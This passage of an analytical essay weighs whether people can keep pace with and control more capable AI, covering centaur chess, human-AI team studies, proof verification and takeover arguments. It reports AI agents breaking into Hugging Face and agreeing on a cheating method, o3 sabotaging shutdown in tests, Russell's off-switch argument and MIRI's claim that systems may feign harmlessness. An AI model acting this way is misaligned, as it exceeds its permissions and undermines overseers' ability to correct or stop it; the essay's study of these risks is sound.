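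Other psychologists dispute this. In 2017 Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three studies with 312 people in which individual IQ explained about 80% of the differences between groups. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the earlier data that year and found little support for a single factor. Christoph Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, replied in 2021 with pooled data from 22 studies and more than 5,000 people. They found the factor again and concluded that how members worked together mattered more than their individual skill.

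The dispute has limited bearing on premise 4, because *c*, like *g*, only compares members of one population. A high *c* means a small group does better than other small groups. *c* doesn't measure how well the group would do against a machine, or how much better a company of 10,000 thinks than a team of five.

Large groups also pay more for coordination. Suppose everyone on a team works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour of that with each colleague. A team of *n* people then has

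*n* × (40 − 0.5 × (*n* − 1))

hours left for the work itself. Ten people have 355 hours, 40 people have 820, and 60 people have only 630. A team of 81 would do nothing but talk. Organisations get round this by dividing people into departments, so that most employees deal with only a few others. The price is that what one department knows may never reach the one that needs it.

AI agents have to coordinate too, since each must read what the others write. The 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident agreed on a method of cheating within hours, which is faster than most companies of that size reach agreement. But in December 2025, Yubin Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT found that teams of agents often do worse than a single agent. Teams with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where agents could divide up the work. Every type of team did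 39–70% worse on planning tasks in which each step depended on the last.

Copies of one model need less explanation than a new colleague, but they share blind spots, while a mixed group of people might not. Developers can reduce this problem by varying the copies. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) quotes a report on a DeepMind team that trained up to ten versions of AlphaZero to play in different styles. The combined system played better than AlphaZero alone and switched to another version when one got stuck.

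Human institutions would therefore probably keep pace with a single AI system that thinks somewhat better than a person, but they would be much less likely to keep pace with many such systems organised like a company. This is why some definitions of superintelligence compare it with large groups of experts.

### Chess players with engines

Chess is the longest-running test of whether people who use AI can keep up with it. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but for years afterwards a person using a chess engine could still beat an engine alone.

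In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) describes a 1998 match in León in which he and Veselin Topalov could each consult a computer during play. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. The engines kept both players from making tactical blunders, which removed Kasparov's advantage in calculation.

In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any mix of people and computers. According to Kasparov, the chess supercomputer Hydra was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. The winners were two American amateurs using three computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398. Without help, a player rated 1685 should score less than one point in 100 games against a grandmaster rated 2500. Kasparov thought they won because they were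 better at getting their computers to look deeply into the right positions.

Even then the advantage was not overwhelming. For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 and about as many by engines alone. Freestyle players produced 85 of the 100 performances that best matched Stockfish's choices, but their average error was slightly larger than the engines'.

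By 2014, human–engine pairs had only a small lead over unaided chess engines. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reported that the pairs led by 53.5 points to 42.5 after 18 of the tournament's 29 rounds, a margin worth about 40 rating points. They had won 24 games and lost 13, a difference that luck alone would produce about one time in ten, and they had played White more often. Nickel, who directed the tournament, thought people helped by comparing several engines and choosing between moves that an engine rated equally. People also slowed their side down and made operating mistakes. In one game, a player missed a win that his opponent had seen, because he trusted engines that rated the winning attack as a draw.

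Three years later, an engine was at least level with the best regular pairs. In *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a forum thread by one of the players, Ozymandias estimated performance ratings after 20 rounds of 2600 for the engine Zor and 2589 and 2588 for the best regular pairs. Such small differences mean little when players draw nearly nine games in ten.

People stayed competitive longest in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. The American player Jon Edwards won a game in 2017 with a bishop move he had prepared in advance, which engines at first rated as a blunder. He writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that engines based on neural networks have since made such wins very rare. Edwards became the 32nd world champion with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error, whereas Hans Berliner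 had won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses. *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (Williamson, 2023), written during the next final, quotes one forum user who had counted 55 draws so far and another who would not be surprised if the final produced a single win, because somebody had miscopied an engine's move.

People stopped adding much strength to chess engines about twenty years after the engines had overtaken them. Marginal Revolution points out that a program now even chooses which engine to trust.

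Part of the reason may be specific to chess. Perfect play probably leads to a draw, so no partner can improve the result against a nearly perfect opponent. Medicine and politics have more room for improvement, so people might contribute there for longer, but AI may also improve faster in those fields than it did in chess. Chess engines took thirty years to go from club level to world champion, while language models mastered the hardest part of FrontierMath in little more than a year.

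### When a person improves on the AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The results below are differences in performance, in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Effect of combining |
|---|---|
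| With people alone | +0.64 |
| With the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| With the better of the two, when people were better | +0.46 |
| With the better of the two, when AI was better | −0.54 |

In the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, people did better with AI than without it on average, but the combination usually did worse than the better of the two alone. In one experiment, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, which used photographs of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

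Combinations of people and AI did better at creating things, such as texts or images, than at choosing between options. The average gain on creative tasks was 0.19, which could be due to chance.

A weaker human partner can lower an AI's accuracy even if they rarely overrule its right answers. Suppose an AI adviser is right about 95% of yes-or-no questions, and a woman can overrule it. Out of 1,000 questions, the adviser gets 50 wrong. She notices and corrects 20 of these, but she also overrules 38 of the 950 right answers, or 4%. Accuracy falls from 95% to 93.2% because she was wrong in 38 of the 58 cases in which she overruled the adviser.

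On questions like these, overruling helps only if it is right more often than wrong. If the adviser's accuracy is *a*, this means that

P(she overrules | adviser wrong) / P(she overrules | adviser right) > *a* / (1 − *a*).

When the AI is 95% accurate, a person who overrules it improves on its accuracy only if she is more than 19 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. In the example, she was 10 times as likely. When the AI is 99% accurate, the ratio has to be above 99. For the fake reviews, it only had to be above 2.7, but somebody who is right 55% of the time and overrules the AI whenever she disagrees has a ratio of just 1.2.

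A person adds nothing to a task once the AI alone gets results as good as any she and the AI could get together. She may still add something after the AI becomes more accurate than she is if she knows something it doesn't, for example that a nurse mixed up two blood samples. The harm from each kind of mistake also matters. If missing a tumour is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should act on any chance of a tumour above one in eleven, though she could also set the AI to use that threshold.

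More recent medical studies also found that people using AI did worse than the AI alone. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave difficult cases to 50 American doctors. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford then tested 1,298 members of the public on written medical scenarios. The language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group. People often left out symptoms or didn't take up a model's correct suggestion. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking about missing symptoms.

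These studies leave out the most hopeful cases. Vaccaro and colleagues could include only tasks that a person and an AI could each attempt alone, and they acknowledge that some tasks may need both. The Riemann proof may have been such a task. Most of the experiments also let people make every final decision. Only three divided the work beforehand according to whether the person or the AI was better at each part, and their average result was positive but too uncertain to be strong evidence.

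A person who adds nothing to an AI's work can still match its results by accepting them. She keeps pace in what she can get done, but the AI does the thinking. If she reviews everything, she will be slower than a rival who doesn't.

### Checking an answer that one could not have found

People can often check an answer they would never have found. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 works. Formal proof extends this to very hard problems. A person who understood none of a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis could still run a proof checker on it and learn whether it is valid. She would also have to make sure that the formal statement matches the theorem she has in mind, which requires understanding the question but not the proof.

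Checking a proof can take longer than finding it if the proof isn't formal. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) describes using AI to look for proofs about Banach spaces, a subject in advanced analysis. Verifying the proofs, rather than producing them, was one of the main bottlenecks. The paper suggests Lean, which checks formal proofs by computer, as the natural next step.

People can check some arguments that are too long for anyone to read in full. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AIs debate in front of a human judge. Suppose one AI claims that 1,024 invoices add up to $3 million, and the other disagrees. The first has to give a total for each half of the invoices, and the second picks the half it disputes. They keep halving the disputed part this way, and after ten rounds they are arguing about one invoice, which the judge can read.

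The method works only if a second AI notices the mistake and the dispute can be narrowed to a question a person can settle. Checking one invoice won't settle an argument about whether to raise interest rates. In such cases people can wait and see what happens, which works well for a forecaster who makes hundreds of predictions but badly for a peace plan that a country can try only once. Judging an answer by how convincing it sounds works even worse, since participants in the persuasion experiments could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

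### Understanding the result

A checked answer may still be one that nobody understands. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on a lecture he gave in July, asks what mathematicians should want if AI can soon do much of their research. "Solve as many problems as possible" is a poor goal, because it rewards wrong proofs. Adding "and verify them" rewards correct proofs that nobody can follow. He ends up with five stages:

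1. Someone or something generates a proof.
2. People or programs verify it.
3. Somebody writes it up so that others can understand it.
4. Other mathematicians digest it, accept it and use it in their own work.
5. It enters the textbooks, with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

AI speeds up generating and verifying proofs the most, so Tao expects proofs to pile up waiting for the later stages, a problem he calls "proof indigestion". Hundreds of results arrived at once in October, two months after he published his essay describing the problem.

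Tao also thinks that AI's fluent writing can make a proof harder to learn from. When a human author struggles with a step, the text usually shows it, perhaps through an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, so the reader knows to slow down. AI-written text tends to present hard and easy steps in the same smooth style. Tao includes a page from a difficult 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, covered in his own frustrated notes, and says that struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought.

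Two studies suggest that AI proofs differ from human ones in structure as well as style. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) measured how much shorter formal proofs become when an intermediate result is proved once and reused. AI-written proofs achieved 31% of the possible reduction in length, compared with 73% for the mostly human proofs in Mathlib. This is a loss, because reusable intermediate results are often what other mathematicians take from a proof. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements* by the earlier results they cite. AI proofs resembled each other nearly twice as much as they resembled the human ones, and were more likely to diverge on propositions with more complex proofs.

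Tao concludes that a proof no human can properly explain is incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. This is a reasonable description of what mathematics is for but a weaker defence of humanity's position, because an AI that proves what people can't has outthought them at proving, even if they call the proof incomplete. Understanding still has practical value. Engineers and physicists won't search the latest journals for a theorem, as Tao said in Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), so a result has to reach the textbooks before most people can use it.

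AI has already begun to help people digest new proofs. *After the heroes*, a blog post from 30 November (McBurnett 2026), lists what followed the Riemann announcement. One mathematician had Claude draft a 73-page account of the proof that states which steps it takes on trust. In ten days, about ninety people and their AI agents translated Alessandro Masullo's 900-page rival proof into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the argument depends on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. No journal could have refereed it that quickly. People with AI kept pace well here, although the agents probably did most of the reading.

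### Choosing the question

Tao's stages begin when somebody already has a problem to solve. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) objects that the most important step can come earlier. Before Turing could prove anything about computation in 1936, he had to notice that a clerk following a rulebook could be treated as a mathematical object, which nobody had set him as a problem.

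In Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, Kit Yates argues that judgement about which results matter will become scarcer than results themselves. A machine could go on forever proving that the square of any multiple of 2 is divisible by 4, the square of any multiple of 3 is divisible by 9, and so on, without adding a new idea.

This is probably the best remaining case for human partners, and METR's staff found models' research designs from November useless. But it rests on what AI does badly now. Choosing a line of research partly means forecasting where it will lead, and Claude Mythos Preview already chose better than Anthropic's researchers more often than not in the company's own tests. People's advantage is more secure on questions about what they want. An AI may be better than an engaged couple at finding a caterer, but the couple remain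 the authority on whether they want a wedding or would rather elope.

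## Whether the more intelligent actor gets its way

Most arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe depend on the idea that whoever thinks best ends up deciding, even if someone else has the formal authority. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) argues that intelligence gives humans power over the world and over other species, and that people are going to build machines with superhuman intelligence. Humans will then have to keep power, forever, over something more powerful than themselves. Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do.

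The worry combines three claims:

- AI is more intelligent than people.
- AI could prevail over people if it tried.
- AI would try.

MIRI also argues separately that a superintelligence would be motivated to disempower humanity and that it would be able to. Evidence for one claim is often poor evidence for another. The Riemann proof, for example, is strong evidence of intelligence but almost no evidence that Claude could win a fight with a government. A takeover requires that AI outthink humans, be motivated to disempower them, and be able to. Someone who gives the first condition a probability of 50%, and each of the others 50% if the ones before it are true, should put the chance of a takeover at 12.5%.

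### The gorilla analogy

Russell's best-known illustration is the gorilla problem, a version of Bostrom's comparison between humanity's fate and that of the gorillas. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Stuart Russell*, the ancestors of the two species separated about ten million years ago. As an argument, the comparison goes like this:

1. Humans are more intelligent than gorillas.
2. That is why humans have power over gorillas.
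3. Machines much more intelligent than people would stand to people as people stand to gorillas.
4. Such machines would therefore have power over people.

A more intelligent actor can harm a less intelligent one without malice. People have harmed gorillas mainly by clearing their forests and hunting them for meat, without any wish to be rid of them. The gorillas had no say in this, or in people's decision to protect the mountain gorillas of the Virunga volcanoes, whose numbers rose as a result from about 250 in the early 1980s to more than 600 by 2016.

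The second premise overstates the importance of individual intelligence. A person alone in the forest without tools would not have power over gorillas, however clever she was. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people were rare and had little effect on other apes. Human brains have not grown since then, but the population has, along with the stock of tools and knowledge that each generation passed on.

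Intelligence was still probably necessary for the culture that gave humans their power, since gorillas had just as much time and accumulated almost no technology. But humans were intelligent for a very long time before they became powerful. An AI might not have to wait, because its training data contain much of what people have written down, and its owner can copy it a million times.

The third premise is weaker. Developers design AI and decide how to train it, and companies own the data centres and pay for the electricity it runs on. Gorillas had no comparable control over humans' design, learning or food supply. Researchers can also test the same model thousands of times, which is how they found the trick that lets an amateur beat KataGo.

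These advantages are large, but they only help if people use them. OpenAI owned the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it took a week after the attack ended to work out that its agents were probably responsible. People can also give up these advantages, for instance by letting AI run the power stations that supply it.

Being better than AI at some things would not necessarily protect people. Russell points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than humans, even for sequences of digits, but this doesn't help them against humans. Likewise, an AI with serious weaknesses could prevail if those weaknesses didn't affect the contest. The gorilla analogy shows that a less intelligent species can lose control of its future, but it leaves open whether a species that builds its own rival would.

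### How much a lead in ability is worth

Outthinking an opponent means making plans that would do better on average if the two met many times. A single result can mislead, since a bad plan sometimes works. In chess, the Elo formula converts a player's rating lead into an expected score per game.

Now suppose that a coin toss settles half of all games. The stronger player's expected score becomes the average of 0.5 and the score the formula gives.

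| Lead in rating points | Expected score | Expected score if a coin toss settles half of the games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

A chess player with an 800-point Elo lead over her opponent almost never loses. If a fair coin toss decided half of their games, she would lose about a quarter of the time, and her results alone would suggest a lead of less than 200 points. Improving further would barely help her, because her average score per game could never exceed 0.75. The advantage that greater intelligence gives therefore depends on the type of contest as well as on the contestants' abilities.

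Luck helps the weaker side most when there is only one contest. Under the coin rule, with no draws, the 800-point favourite would win an 11-game match about 96% of the time. MIRI expects a superintelligence to have an even bigger advantage, since it could prepare many ways of taking over and only one would have to work. But the attempts would not be independent, because the first failure would warn people, who might well switch the system off before the second.

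Missing information limits a clever actor too. A brilliant buyer can pay too much for a house if only the seller, a person of ordinary intelligence, knows that the basement floods. The buyer could hire a surveyor, but a survey takes time and the seller may not allow one.

The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly argues that knowledge in general comes from testing explanations against reality, not from running an algorithm faster. MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people. It concedes that such a nation might not develop technology 10,000 times faster, just as a car that is 100 times faster doesn't make grocery shopping 100 times faster. But it argues that fast thinkers would plan like the designers of space probes, who run cheap simulations to avoid expensive tests, and would prefer very small machines or microbes,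 which they could test quickly.

That would help, but MIRI also claims that such a nation would make about 200 years of scientific progress every week. Ten thousand weeks is about 192 years, but that counts only thinking. By Amdahl's law, waiting for experiments would then take up almost all of the time, so the 200-year figure could be close to right only if careful planning removed nearly all of the waiting.

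Russell, whom MIRI quotes, compares the world to a larger chessboard on which machines may one day make better moves than people. MIRI adds that the real world favours the stronger player even more than chess does, because there are so many more moves to choose from. This is plausible for computer attacks, where a defender has to protect every entrance. But a chess engine can compute exactly how each of its moves will change the board, and nobody has a simulator that accurate for a parliament or a war.

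### Poker, Diplomacy and negotiation

Games with hidden information are a better guide to such contests than chess. In poker, a player who bets only on strong hands reveals them by betting, so she has to bluff, and she can calculate how often. Suppose the pot holds $100 and she bets another $100. Her opponent must risk $100 to win $200, so calling breaks even if one in three of her bets is a bluff. If she bluffs exactly that often, at random, he cannot gain by always calling or always folding.

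Pluribus, a program that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm presented in *Science* in 2019, learned strategies of this kind for six-player poker by playing against copies of itself. After a practice hand, it calculated how much better other actions would have done and made those actions more likely in future. In its main test, it played 10,000 hands over 12 days against professionals, five at a time. It won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand, or $4.80 if the big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) is $100.

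After 10,000 hands, Pluribus's lead was just under two standard errors (0.025 big blinds each), even though Brown and Sandholm had used a statistical method that removes much of the luck. Pluribus was probably better than some of the best players in the world, but any of them could easily have won money from it in one evening.

The board game Diplomacy adds negotiation. Seven players, each controlling a European power, talk in private and then move at the same time, and they don't have to keep their promises. In 2022 Meta announced Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning program. It predicted the other players' moves from the board and their messages, chose a move that did well against those predictions, and wrote messages to fit its plan. In 40 anonymous online games, its average score was about twice that of its human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of players who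 had played more than one game.

In 2024 Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen more games with Cicero, with over 200 hours of human play. Cicero usually outplayed the people because of its strategy, but it was poor at deception and persuasion. Language models have improved a lot since Cicero, and in the persuasion experiments they changed more minds than champion debaters did, at least when there was no limit on how much they wrote.

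Hidden information no longer seems to be much protection. In the board game Stratego, players cannot see which pieces their opponent has placed where, and for years programs failed to match the best players. In 2025 Samuel Sokota and colleagues reported a program that played far above human level and had cost a few thousand dollars to train.

Negotiation differs from these games because both sides can gain, and either can walk away. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues held a competition in 2025 in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with each other more than 180,000 times. Dominant agents were good at claiming a large share, but warm ones did better on all the main measures, partly because they reached more deals. This suggests that a negotiator who only tries to outsmart the other side may fail to reach a deal. Because both sides were AI, the competition doesn't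 show how people would fare against AI negotiators.

### The case that intelligence is not power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the claim that intelligence leads to power. They consider superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, incoherent. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they argue that the word "intelligence" conflates capability, which is what a system can do, with power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. In their view, humans became powerful by using tools, and AI is another tool, which people can and should remain in control of. They expect people and organisations to keep that control, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI.

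They explained the reasoning further in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. AI does good or harm when somebody deploys it, and many of the limits on its power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of the delay are well known. Even if an AI designed a perfect replacement, installing it would still have to wait for funding, regulatory approval and retraining.

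This argument is persuasive about things that need other people's consent. But the journalist Derek Thompson, who called their essay one of the best pieces of writing he had seen about AI, asked what happens if it is wrong. He agreed with them about jobs but worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, comes closest to revising the argument. They acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of adoption. The outcome then depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on how much effort society puts into resilience, such as faster software repairs and better screening of orders for synthetic biology. They note that free programs have been superhuman at finding software flaws for years, and that defenders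 benefited more because they had deeper access to their own systems. They also admit that the early internet was rough, with 15-year-olds bringing down major shopping sites.

Narayanan and Kapoor's concession also applies to an agent that acts against its owner's wishes, because such an agent, like any other attacker, needs no one to adopt it. Two months after the essay appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without permission. Narayanan and Kapoor had also written in 2025 that keeping AI under control did not seem particularly hard, which now looks optimistic. They have not withdrawn the framework, and according to *At a glance*, a list of their essays up to August 2026, they are expanding the original essay into a book.

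Another reason to doubt that the best thinkers end up in charge is that experts often work for people less able than they are. Some of the most gifted physicists alive built the atomic bomb, but politicians and generals decided what to do with it. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition urging President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first making the surrender terms public. Truman did not see it before the bombing. Szilard may well have been cleverer than anyone who ignored him, but they controlled the military.

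### Strategic advantage

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that an actor with a large enough lead in thinking can gain other kinds of power. A system that was very good at hacking could steal money and use it to pay people to build its designs. He calls a lead sufficient for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". Whether anyone gets one depends heavily on how fast AI improves. A system six months ahead of its nearest rival is about 1.4 times as capable if ability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

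MIRI compares a conflict between humans and a more intelligent AI to a modern army meeting one from the eleventh century. It also doubts that humans would remain useful enough for the AI to keep around. Some people hope that AI would trade with humans because, as economists have known since David Ricardo, a country can gain from trade even with a partner that is worse at producing everything. MIRI replies that humans did not keep trading with horses after inventing the car. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from around 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

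The comparison with horses is a bit unfair, because horses never owned the farms. People own nearly everything at present, and courts and police enforce their ownership. An AI would have to overcome those institutions or persuade people to hand over what they own. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) criticises writers who treat AGI as a universal solvent that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. Institutions are tougher than that, and they are the main reason clever employees rarely overthrow their employers.

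But the experts they restrain are only slightly more able than the people around them. A company director who cannot follow her engineer's calculations can hire a second engineer to check them. Her engineer also needs a salary and sleep, could go to prison and cannot copy himself. If an AI were better than every available engineer, only another AI could check its work properly. That check might be enough if the two AIs had different weaknesses and no reason to cooperate. The evidence so far is mixed, because hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face and one refused.

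An actor's position can matter more than its intelligence. In AD 41, officers of the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperor's bodyguards, killed Caligula, and the guard put Claudius in his place. They were armed and had access to the emperor, so they did not need to be the most intelligent men in Rome. Similarly, a mediocre AI that runs a country's payments may have more power than a brilliant one that only answers geometry questions. People decide which systems get such positions, at least at first, and this is a much better reason for confidence than doubts about how intelligent AI will become.

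### Whether AI would try

Pinker, as quoted by Russell, argues that people who fear an AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". LeCun agrees that AI will have no instinct for self-preservation unless somebody builds one in, and he has often said that the desire to dominate is not correlated with intelligence in humans.

Russell replies that no instinct is needed. If an agent has an 80% chance of finishing its task when left running, and a 10% chance of being switched off first, its overall chance of finishing is 72%. Disabling the switch raises that to 80%, so an agent whose only objective is to finish has a reason to disable it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell answers that the program could understand the trouble and still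 not count it as a problem, because nobody had made avoiding it part of the objective.

The arithmetic is right, but it applies to an agent that pursues one fixed objective and gets no credit for stopping when told to. It is unclear how closely today's models resemble that. In 2025 the research group Palisade gave OpenAI's o3 some problems to work through and warned it that a shutdown was coming. Even when instructed to allow the shutdown, o3 sabotaged it in 7 of 100 runs, and without that instruction it did so in 79. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test with a clearer statement that the shutdown took priority over the problems, and the models complied every time. The sabotage looks more like confusion about instructions than a desire to survive, but an operator who words instructions badly could still encounter it.

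MIRI would add that good behaviour in tests proves little about a system that knows it cannot win yet, since such a system has an obvious reason to pretend to be harmless. That could be true, but it also means no amount of good behaviour could count against MIRI's view. Studying the inner workings of models would provide better evidence, but MIRI and its critics agree that researchers still understand rather little about them.

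An AI might also help someone prevail without trying to prevail itself. If a system could outmanoeuvre governments, a general or company director with sole control of it could use it to do the same. People using AI would then still be in charge, but most of the population might see little benefit in that.
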